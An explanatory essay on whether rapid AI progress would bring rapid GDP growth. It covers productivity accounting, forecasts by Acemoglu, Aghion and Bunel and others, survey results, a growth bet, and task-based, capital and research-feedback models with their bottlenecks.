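# Would rapid AI progress bring rapid GDP growth? Output, labour supply and leisure

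## What growth forecasts for AI claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise economic output by letting machines do work that today only people can do. Estimates of how much faster an economy would then grow vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over a decade. Some people close to the AI industry speak of the whole economy growing by 30 percent a year or more, compared with recent growth of about 2.5 percent a year in the United States. Many forecasters who expect AI to become far more capable still expect fairly ordinary growth, so the dispute cannot be only about the technology.

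### Output, hours and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. When people say that the economy grew, they usually mean that real GDP rose.

Production uses labour, which economists count in hours, and capital, which includes buildings, machines, software and the data centres that run AI. The labour share is the fraction of national income that workers receive as pay. It is about 60% in the United States, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of scenarios that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital, so it rises when an economy produces more with the same hours and machines.

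Output equals hours worked times output per hour. For small changes, therefore:

*growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in hours*

Output is, by definition, output per hour multiplied by hours worked. If output per hour rises by 3 percent while people cut their hours by 1 percent, output rises by about 2 percent.

Output per hour can rise because TFP rises or because each hour of work has more capital behind it. With a labour share of 60 percent:

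*growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + 0.4 × growth in capital per hour*

Higher TFP also raises the return on investment, and in standard models capital then grows until its ratio to output returns to its previous level. In that case, capital per hour and output per hour grow at the same rate, and the equation reduces to the rule of thumb that the eventual gain in output per hour is the gain in TFP divided by 0.6.

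The rule helps in comparing forecasts, because some forecasters quote TFP and others quote output per hour. In a study reported by TIME, Anthropic's researchers estimated that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in US output per hour. They multiplied this by 0.6 to get a TFP gain of 1.1 points. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, told TIME that in economic models of this kind, growth in output per hour equals GDP growth if labour supply stays fixed. That is a strong assumption, because people who can buy more with an hour's pay may choose to work fewer hours, and GDP would then rise by less than output per hour.

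### A higher level or a higher growth rate

A technology can raise output once or keep raising it. Suppose AI raises an economy's output by 10 percent, and firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth is about one point a year higher during that decade and then returns to its old rate, while output stays 10 percent above its old path. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a forecast that roughly follows this pattern in September 2025. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a compendium of such forecasts, reports that the group expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by only 3.7 percent by 2075.

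A lasting rise in the growth rate is a far bigger claim, because it compounds. For this reason, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) advises forecasters to decide first how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at 16.6 percent would make people a hundred times as rich as today. If an economy grows by only 2 percent a year for the first five years, it needs about 6 percent in each of the next ten to double on time.

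Moll and Imas suspect that most people would forecast much lower growth rates if they started from the level of wealth they expect. That seems right, although finding a level of wealth unbelievable is weak evidence that an economy can't reach it.

### The range of forecasts

Acemoglu's April 2024 paper is usually cited as the low estimate. It forecasts, as quoted by Cunningham, that AI will bring "no more than a 0.71% increase in total factor productivity over 10 years", or about 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu calculates this from the share of tasks AI will affect and the savings on each. By the rule of thumb, output would end up about 1.2 percent higher. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's.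 In March 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add just under 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in US output per hour for ten years, once most businesses had adopted it. All three forecasts drew on evidence about AI systems from 2024 or earlier, which could do much less than current ones.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts in industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, both in the years to 2030 and in the years to 2050. Respondents were also asked to assume "rapid" progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and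 physical tasks and does the work as cheaply and reliably as they do. In that case, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year in 2045–49, the median superforecaster 4.0 percent and the median AI expert 5.3 percent. The economists were far from sure, and their typical range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from 1 to 7 percent.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, puts real US GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion if growth is 3.5 percent a year and $43.7 trillion if it is 2.5 percent. The extra point of annual growth would add $11 trillion to GDP in that year.

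Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, but that is now the least useful number in the survey because AI has advanced a great deal since February 2026. Even Moll and Imas, who doubt the growth forecasts, write that the explosion in capabilities is already happening. The conditional forecasts remain more useful, since they concern what the economy would do if the technology arrived. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance of the long-run forecasts and found that most of it came from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI. Disagreement about capabilities accounted for only 5.2 percent, a figure that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*. This is evidence against Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become. Some of the remaining variance may reflect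 respondents who pictured different machines under the same label, but this would have to account for a large share of it for Cunningham to be right.

The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its standing panel between 16 June and 7 July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent. This panel includes computer scientists and people from the AI industry as well as economists, and the question covered all advanced economies, so its higher median forecast does not show that economists changed their minds.

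Well-known figures in AI give much larger numbers, several of which Moll and Imas collect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in The New York Times in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, though three doublings over the decade would need only 23 percent a year. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both say "could" without giving a probability, so their figures are hard to compare with a survey median.

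Formal models can produce such rates too. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh got growth of 18 percent a year in March 2024 by assuming that machines take over all work within 20 years. In the GATE model of the research group Epoch AI, growth can pass 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of useful tasks, and it passes 30 percent, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI does 50 to 70 percent of them. According to Cunningham, the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, citing longer timelines and doubts about the model. Anthropic's own scenarios are more cautious than its chief executive's statements. By 2030, AI makes US GDP 1.6 percent higher than it would otherwise be in the "modest" scenario, 8.3 percent in the "substantial" one and 32.4 percent in the "extreme" one. Growth reaches 15 percent a year only in the extreme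 scenario, which some economists who reviewed the work considered closer to a thought experiment.

Forecasts for the coming year show almost none of this. *华尔街集体预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 citing Bloomberg, reports that large banks expect US growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, after 2.6 percent in 2026. The Federal Reserve's median projection in September was 2.4 percent, while Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, suggested that AI could bring 4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The banks expect a slowdown mainly because AI investment is passing its period of fastest growth. Their forecasts for 2027 therefore depend heavily on how much companies spend on building AI, and give little indication of how the finished systems will affect production later.

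The table converts some of these rates into levels by assuming that each rate stays constant for 15 years, an assumption most of the forecasters did not make.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.4 | Median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues, all things considered |
| 3.5% | 1.7 | The same economists, if AI progress is rapid |
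| 5% | 2.1 | Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, if AI progress is rapid |
| 10% | 4.2 | Lower end of Amodei's range |
| 15% | 8.1 | Upper end of Amodei's range; Anthropic's extreme scenario |
| 30% | 51 | Aschenbrenner |
| 100% | 32,768 | Douglas, as Moll and Imas read the remark |

### A bet on 15 percent

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier.

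The bettors chose the peak as the baseline so that a recovery from a recession would not count. If output fell by 20 percent and then returned to its earlier level, it would grow by 25 percent during the recovery without making people richer than before the slump. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population. If official statistics one day counted AI systems too, rapid growth in their number could hold down GDP per person even during an enormous boom.

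At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. Both sides found these odds acceptable, but that does not establish what probability either assigns to fast growth. The optimists may be more confident than the odds suggest, because a cash prize is worth less to a winner in an economy that has just grown explosively. Still, 20 percent is high compared with the surveys. The institute's median panellist gave a 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth in 2050, which is a lower threshold and a much later date than in the bet, and that estimate assumed rapid AI progress.

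### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. A textbook growth model produces it with innocent-looking numbers, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally holds output back. Their objection is that such a result depends on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
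2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. The assumption fails if demand shifts towards goods and services that still need people or scarce physical inputs: messy jobs that resist automation, for example, or services that customers want from a human being.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value on a large scale.
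5. AI automates research and development, and technology itself then improves explosively.

They think growth is extremely unlikely to exceed 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, but insist that this is not a forecast.

Of the five, the case against double-digit growth depends mostly on slow adoption and on spending that shifts towards work that machines cannot do. Either would hold growth down year after year. A single cyber disaster lowers the level of output only once, so if the economy would otherwise grow 15 percent a year, keeping growth below 10 percent would take new losses of more than 5 percent of GDP every year.

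### From capability to measured GDP

An AI system that can do a job produces nothing until firms adopt it. They also have to reorganise work around it and find enough power, chips and customers, and the tasks people still do can slow down the rest. Economists in the institute's survey gave reasons like these for expecting great progress in AI but ordinary GDP growth. They noted that electrification and the personal computer took decades to show up in productivity.

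Higher output per hour then changes how many hours people work. Higher pay can draw people into work, greater wealth can let them leave it, and automation can push them out. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and the economists attributed about half of the fall to AI. The whole fall would lower annual growth in output per adult by roughly half a percentage point. The effect could be much larger. If output per hour doubled in 15 years and people worked a fifth less in response, output would rise by 60 percent, and annual growth would be 3.2 percent instead of 4.7 percent.

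Finally, statisticians have to turn what people produce into a GDP figure, which leaves out the free time people gain and much of what they get without paying. GDP can also misstate AI's role in paid production. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that companies often record the cost of training a model as an operating expense when it is an investment. GDP can therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it includes heavy spending on equipment, while understating the wider productivity gains that follow.

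## How automating tasks raises output

Acemoglu's forecast and the tenfold larger one by Aghion and Bunel both come from a single multiplication. If one task takes up 5 percent of an economy's costs and a new tool makes it 20 percent cheaper, firms can produce the same output for 1 percent less. They can use the labour and capital they save to produce about 1 percent more. In general, TFP rises by roughly the task's share of costs times the percentage saved on it. Economists call this Hulten's theorem, after a 1978 paper by Charles Hulten.

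Applying the theorem takes very little information. In an efficient economy, firms already use workers and machines where they are worth most, so rearranging them slightly gains almost nothing. A forecaster can therefore ignore how firms will reorganise, as long as the saving is small.

### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to AI with four inputs. They are the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with, the share of those tasks on which AI would pay for itself, the average saving in labour costs, and the labour share of the affected work. The labour share comes in because the saving applies only to what firms spend on labour. The MIT Stone Center compares Acemoglu's values with those of Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*:

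| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

With the labour share of 57 percent that Aghion and Bunel took from the 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper, the result is the more familiar 0.71 percent rather than 0.66 percent.

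The exposure figure makes the most difference to the result. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether language models could greatly shorten particular tasks. Aghion and Bunel prefer a figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require and found about 60 percent of US work exposed. With that one change, Acemoglu's result would be 2 percent.

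Acemoglu's choice for the second input is the hardest to defend. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and it describes what was worth automating at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. In the same study, the share rises to about 50 percent within ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year, roughly the recent decline in computing costs, and to about 80 percent if they halve every year.

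To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averages the productivity gains from two experiments, 14 percent for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant and 40 percent for analysts. Aghion and Bunel instead use the 25 percent gain that the customer service staff reached later, and they add an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because the programming task was so narrow.

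Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, depending on which studies one relies on. As a check, they also looked at earlier waves of technology. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year with electricity in Europe in the 1920s and by 0.8 points with computers in the United States around 2000. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also applies Acemoglu's formula, with newer inputs. All of these forecasts are of a one-time rise in productivity, and Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's effect on research.

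### Why the rule fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem uses each task's present share of costs, but a large saving changes that share. If a task becomes far cheaper and people use only a little more of it, they spend less on it in total, so the same percentage saving on that task later lowers total costs by less. How much spending changes depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. As a task's price falls, spending on it stays the same if the elasticity is one and falls if the elasticity is below one.

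The table shows how much output rises as a group of tasks gets cheaper in an economy where labour is the only input. The tasks initially account for 10 percent of costs. In the first case that share stays fixed, and in the second the elasticity is 0.5.

| Fall in the cost of the tasks | Gain with a fixed cost share | Gain with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 6% |
| 90% | 26% | 15% |
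| 99% | 58% | 21% |
| 100% (free) | unlimited | 23% |

After a fall of 99 percent, the tasks make up only about 1 percent of costs, so there is little left to save.

The rule's error is small for most published forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind Anthropic's scenarios, compares the rule with the exact solution of its model. In the "substantial" scenario, the rule gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent by 2030 and the exact solution gives 2.9 percent. In the "extreme" scenario, the figures are 14.4 and 13.4 percent. But even in the extreme scenario, AI lowers the cost of the work it does by only about 55 percent. The rule can't be used to work out what happens when machines do a large part of all work for almost nothing, which is the question behind the explosive forecasts.

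### Output as a combination of tasks

To answer that question, economists write output as a combination of tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the following form, apart from a factor for general productivity:

*Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))*

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that the economy performs, the α's are weights for how much each task matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. People or machines can perform any task:

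*Yᵢ = output per machine × machines + output per worker × workers*

A machine can therefore fully replace a worker within a task, but if σ is below one, extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another.

The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which Jones (2026) borrows from the economist Michael Kremer in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A rubber seal failed in the cold and destroyed the whole shuttle, and better engines would not have helped. Radiology is a more everyday example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists today than there were then, because they do more than read scans.

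In this model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because firms switch to machines as soon as they cost the same as workers. The gain comes later, as machines keep getting better at the task while workers hardly improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US business, the productivity of machines on a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

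Those numbers are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum for the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. AI may also differ from earlier machines in that a new model can take on a task for a small fraction of the worker's wage, so the switch brings an immediate gain.

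### What happens when some tasks become free

With σ at 0.5, the exponent inside the formula is −1, and output becomes:

*Y = 1 / (α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …)*

Suppose there are only two tasks, each with a weight of one half, and one unit of each gives one unit of output. If machines then perform an unlimited amount of the first task, its term in the denominator drops to zero, but the second task's term is still one half, so output is 2. The second task is now a bottleneck, because further progress on the first cannot raise output.

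If the people who used to do the first task all move to the second, twice as many people work on it, so Y₂ rises to 2 and output rises to 4. If they stop working instead, output stays at 2.

The same reasoning works for any number of tasks, as long as labour is the only input. When tasks with a cost share of s become free, output grows by a factor of 1/(1−s) because those tasks no longer hold production back. It grows by the same factor again when the whole workforce moves to the tasks that remain. Together that makes 1/(1−s)², which is 1.23 if a tenth of tasks become free and 4 if half do. For other elasticities below one, the exponent is 1/(1−σ) instead of 2:

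| Elasticity σ | A tenth of tasks free | Half free | Nine tenths free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 10 | about 2,150 |

Jones and Tonetti get much smaller estimates from a similar exercise. They calculate that if all software became free, US GDP would rise by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 0.7 percent with an elasticity of 0.25. They take cognitive work to be a third of GDP. If AI did all of it for free, GDP would rise by just under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3.

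That last figure depends heavily on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that every other input stays fixed, which means the people who used to do the cognitive work, half of all paid labour in their example, produce nothing afterwards. If those people moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, while the machines stayed as they were, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. That is two and a half times as large, though still modest for making a third of the economy free.

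### Evidence on the elasticity

Economists have no direct measurement of σ for all the tasks in an economy, so they infer it from broader categories. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues finds an average of 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Firms can use more capital either by giving machines new tasks or by relying more on the tasks that machines already do. The estimates include both responses, but σ measures only the shift between tasks, so it should be lower. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

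They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, after rising in the late 1990s. We would expect this fall if σ is below one, because people did not find enough new uses for computing power to offset its collapsing price. This is probably the best available evidence for thinking about AI, since computing power did become almost free.

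Korinek and colleagues use a higher value, 0.5, which derives from Humlum's estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates exceed one, including some that Burstein, Morales and Vogel base on occupations. An elasticity above one would overturn the argument, because no task would be essential and making even one free would allow unlimited output. But substitution between occupations is a doubtful guide to substitution between tasks. Nurses and doctors both take medical histories, so a hospital can replace some doctors with nurses, or some nurses with doctors, but it still needs the histories.

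If σ is 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's own figures imply that productivity from every source except the machines' lead over people fell by at least 0.9 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. That is hard to believe, so either σ is lower or ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation.

On balance, the evidence favours an elasticity below one, and the bottleneck argument holds for any value in that range. The exact value is much less certain, and it matters a great deal for large changes. If half of all tasks became free, output would rise 2.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and tenfold with 0.7. All the estimates also come from economies in which people still did a large share of the work.

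### Physical work, scarce inputs and human services

The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues cover only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers. The rest work in jobs such as construction, transport, cooking and personal care. In the labour-only example with an elasticity of 0.5, if all the work of the cognitive occupations became free, output would rise sevenfold if everyone in them moved to the other jobs and 2.7-fold if nobody moved.

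The actual figure would probably be closer to the lower one for some years. In normal times, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job take one outside the cognitive occupations, and a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. Jones and Tonetti list other work they expect people to do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or caring for a confused dementia patient at night.

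Some inputs stay scarce no matter how many people or machines are available. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that energy and physical goods depend on both. Political and organisational change can be slow.

How tightly such an input limits output depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose the input accounts for 5 percent of costs today and its quantity can never increase. Even if everything else became free, output could not exceed 20 times its present level with an elasticity of 0.5, or 3.6 times with 0.3. Approaching those ceilings within 15 years would require growth of about 22 percent a year in the first case and 9 percent in the second. A single fixed input of this size would therefore rule out 15 years of double-digit growth if the elasticity were 0.3, but would allow a very long boom if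 it were 0.5.

Some services limit growth in a way that better machines cannot fix, because buyers want them from a human being. Jones mentions art, music and sport, where the person is part of what people pay for. As other things get cheaper, such services take up a growing share of spending, and economic growth depends more on how fast they can expand.

This limit is less strict than a shortage of land because people who lose other work can move into these services. If these services made up a tenth of costs, everything else became free and the whole workforce moved into them, the labour-only example would give the hundredfold rise in the table. An economy can become very rich despite a preference for human service, but that preference could keep growth from staying explosive once most people already work in such services.

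### AI that can replace workers broadly

All these calculations start from a fixed list of tasks that AI takes over. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) instead consider AI that can flexibly replace people across most or all tasks, which would remove many bottlenecks at once. Once machines can do electrical work, for example, firms can make up for a shortage of electricians by building more machines. Their paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, concludes that growth could plausibly become about ten times as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, and list regulation, land, energy and the supply of capital among the possible obstacles.

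They also complain, fairly, that people who invoke bottlenecks rarely say how much growth a given bottleneck would allow. A fixed input that makes up 5 percent of costs does limit growth, but whether that limit matters in the next 15 years depends on an elasticity that nobody knows precisely. Their answer to the preference for human service is weaker, because some concertgoers will care whether a violinist is human even if a machine can do everything a violinist does.

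The task model supports much of their case. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, output quadruples each time the share of tasks that need people halves. Going from 100 percent to 50 percent therefore multiplies output by as much as going from 2 percent to 1 percent, so the early stages of automation can look disappointing even if the later ones transform the economy. Jones accepts this and expects the large gains to come late, because growth speeds up only after machines have taken over nearly all the bottleneck tasks.

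Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon that happens. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously the economists take bottlenecks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation. The blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Estimates of σ cannot settle when machines will be able to do the remaining work, because they are based on past data.

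The optimists' case also depends on capable robots. If AI could write every program but not rewire a house, electricians would be as scarce as before, and demand for them would rise as the rest of the economy grew.

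## How capital and automated research could keep growth accelerating

If half of all tasks became free, output in the labour-only example would quadruple and then stop rising, because nothing in that economy keeps growing once people have moved to the remaining tasks. Growth stays fast only if an economy can use some input to make more of that same input. Labour is unlikely to be that input, since higher output does not produce more workers quickly enough. Machines could be if they did all the work of building machines, and ideas could be if AI did the research.

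### Machines that build machines

Every economy already uses capital to make capital. The textbook explanation of why this does not lead to runaway growth is a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. People save a fixed share of output and invest it, while some of the existing capital wears out:

*growth in capital = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate*

Suppose an economy saves 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. If a unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, capital grows by 3.3 percent. But the number of workers is fixed, so each extra machine adds less than the one before it, and output per unit of capital falls. When that ratio reaches 0.2, saving is just enough to replace worn-out capital, and growth stops. With a labour share of 60 percent, output ends up about 40 percent above its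 starting level. Further growth has to come from better technology.

Full automation takes the workers out of the problem. If machines can do every task, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and output per unit of capital no longer falls as capital accumulates. Economists write this as *Y = AK*, where K is capital and A is output per unit of capital. Then:

*growth in output = saving rate × A − depreciation rate*

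The same economy now grows by 3.3 percent a year indefinitely if A is one third, and by 20 percent if A is one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth of 30 percent would require an A of 1.4, so each machine would have to build another in under nine months.

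Even the 3.3 percent figure depends on capital staying as productive without workers. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations from an economy in which a unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year, but only because people work alongside it. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so its separate contribution is about 0.16 units, and saving 25 percent of that would not replace the capital that wears out. Machines that could replace everyone would therefore speed up growth only if they were also cheap.

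Trammell and Korinek argue that machines that can do a person's work will eventually be cheap enough to replace workers, even if the machines never improve, because wages keep rising while the cost of the machines stays the same. This argument works for any starting cost, so it is little help in predicting when the switch will happen. If such a machine costs ten times as much as the worker it replaces and wages grow by 2 percent a year, the switch comes after 116 years. Rapid AI progress could shorten that wait. Better machines also raise A after the switch, so growth speeds up instead of settling at a constant rate. For example, the number of machines might double one year and triple the next.

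Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about preferences, people won't respond to all this wealth by cutting their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration. Suppose that doubling a household's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was, and that the household discounts the future by 2 percent a year. With an A of one, investment earns 95 percent a year after depreciation. The household then wants its consumption to grow by about 46 percent a year, so it has to save just over half its income. The 25 percent in the example is low by comparison. Saving also depends on who owns the machines. People who live mainly on capital income currently save more than people who live on wages, so a shift towards capital income could raise saving, but in some models most of the capital belongs to retirees who are keen to spend it.

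If machines can build machines but consumer goods still need human work, consumption grows more slowly than capital. Suppose consumer industries have a capital share of 40 percent and an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and labour. Growth of 20 percent a year in the stock of machines would then raise consumption by about 8 percent a year. If the elasticity is lower, consumption is limited by how much workers can do. GDP counts the new machines as well as the consumer goods, so it could grow much faster than living standards.

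Land and natural resources are harder to multiply. Trammell and Korinek assume an elasticity of substitution of one between these and all other inputs, so long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by one minus the capital share. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent when the capital share is one third, and by 20 percent when it is 95 percent and land takes the other 5. The assumption is generous, since a lower elasticity would bring back the ceiling on output. They defend it by noting that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, with no clear upward trend, and that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. This is decent evidence that resources won't run short soon, but much weaker evidence that they would suffice for an economy fifty times as large.

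### Research that speeds itself up

A rising A depends on research, and research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. Growth models usually capture this with an equation of the following kind:

*growth rate of knowledge = constant × research^λ ÷ knowledge^β*

Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3. Each time knowledge doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. In the long run, knowledge grows a third as fast as research effort, and if research effort stops growing, knowledge growth slows toward zero.

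Automation changes this because knowledge can then increase the amount of research. The simplest case is AI software, as in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, who then find still better algorithms. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to the quality of the software, the growth rate of software is proportional to *knowledge^(λ−β)*. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

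Past growth rates can indicate which is true. When software improves at a steady rate, λ times the growth of research effort must equal β times the growth of software. If software has improved faster than research effort has grown, that suggests λ is larger than β. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's growth model, cites estimates that the raw computing power needed to reach a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At the slow end of that range, software efficiency rises by about 70 percent a year, so the loop would meet this condition if research effort had grown more slowly.

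It is hard to decide what counts as effort. AI researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments, and better code doesn't produce more chips. A million researchers working at once may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiment to finish, which lowers λ. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research could speed up growth if many researchers can usefully work in parallel, but may not transform the economy unless machines also take over production. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research when growth isn't steady among the things economists still have to measure. This is the return that would matter during a takeoff, because growth would be far from steady.

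Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the argument from one kind of research to several. They describe a technological loop, in which progress in one research sector can help another, as when better software speeds up chip design. They also describe an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their analysis, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. Software research could therefore fall short of this condition by itself and still lead to explosive growth with help from the rest of the economy.

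In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5 percent of research in other sectors. This leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in finite time. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent it if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but nobody has yet established that the real economy meets this condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimating the condition, with the economic loop included, as future work. A burst of progress in software also need not raise GDP immediately, because free software alone would add little to it.

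### Two simulations based on past automation

Jones and Tonetti combine capital and research in one model and base its numbers on the history of automation. Their estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people comes from splitting TFP growth into two parts:

*TFP growth = improvement from people and other sources + capital share × machines' lead over people*

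For US private business from 1950 to 2023, this comes to roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Nearly all the growth came from better machines. The near-zero contribution from people excludes education, which official statisticians already count as an improvement in the quality of labour. To illustrate what remains, Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today is than a graduate of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

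The capital share belongs in the formula because it measures how much of the economy's work benefits when machines improve. This is why growth would have been so much lower if automation had stopped in 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that the capital share would have dropped to almost nothing, compared with the actual 42 percent in 2023. Freezing automation in 1987 instead would have reduced TFP growth by at least 57 percent in the motor industry, 50 percent in retail and 20 percent in computers.

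This accounting relies on ChatGPT's estimate that the automated share of tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. It also assumes that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. That seems plausible, since work that people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines. But Jones and Tonetti leave it for others to test.

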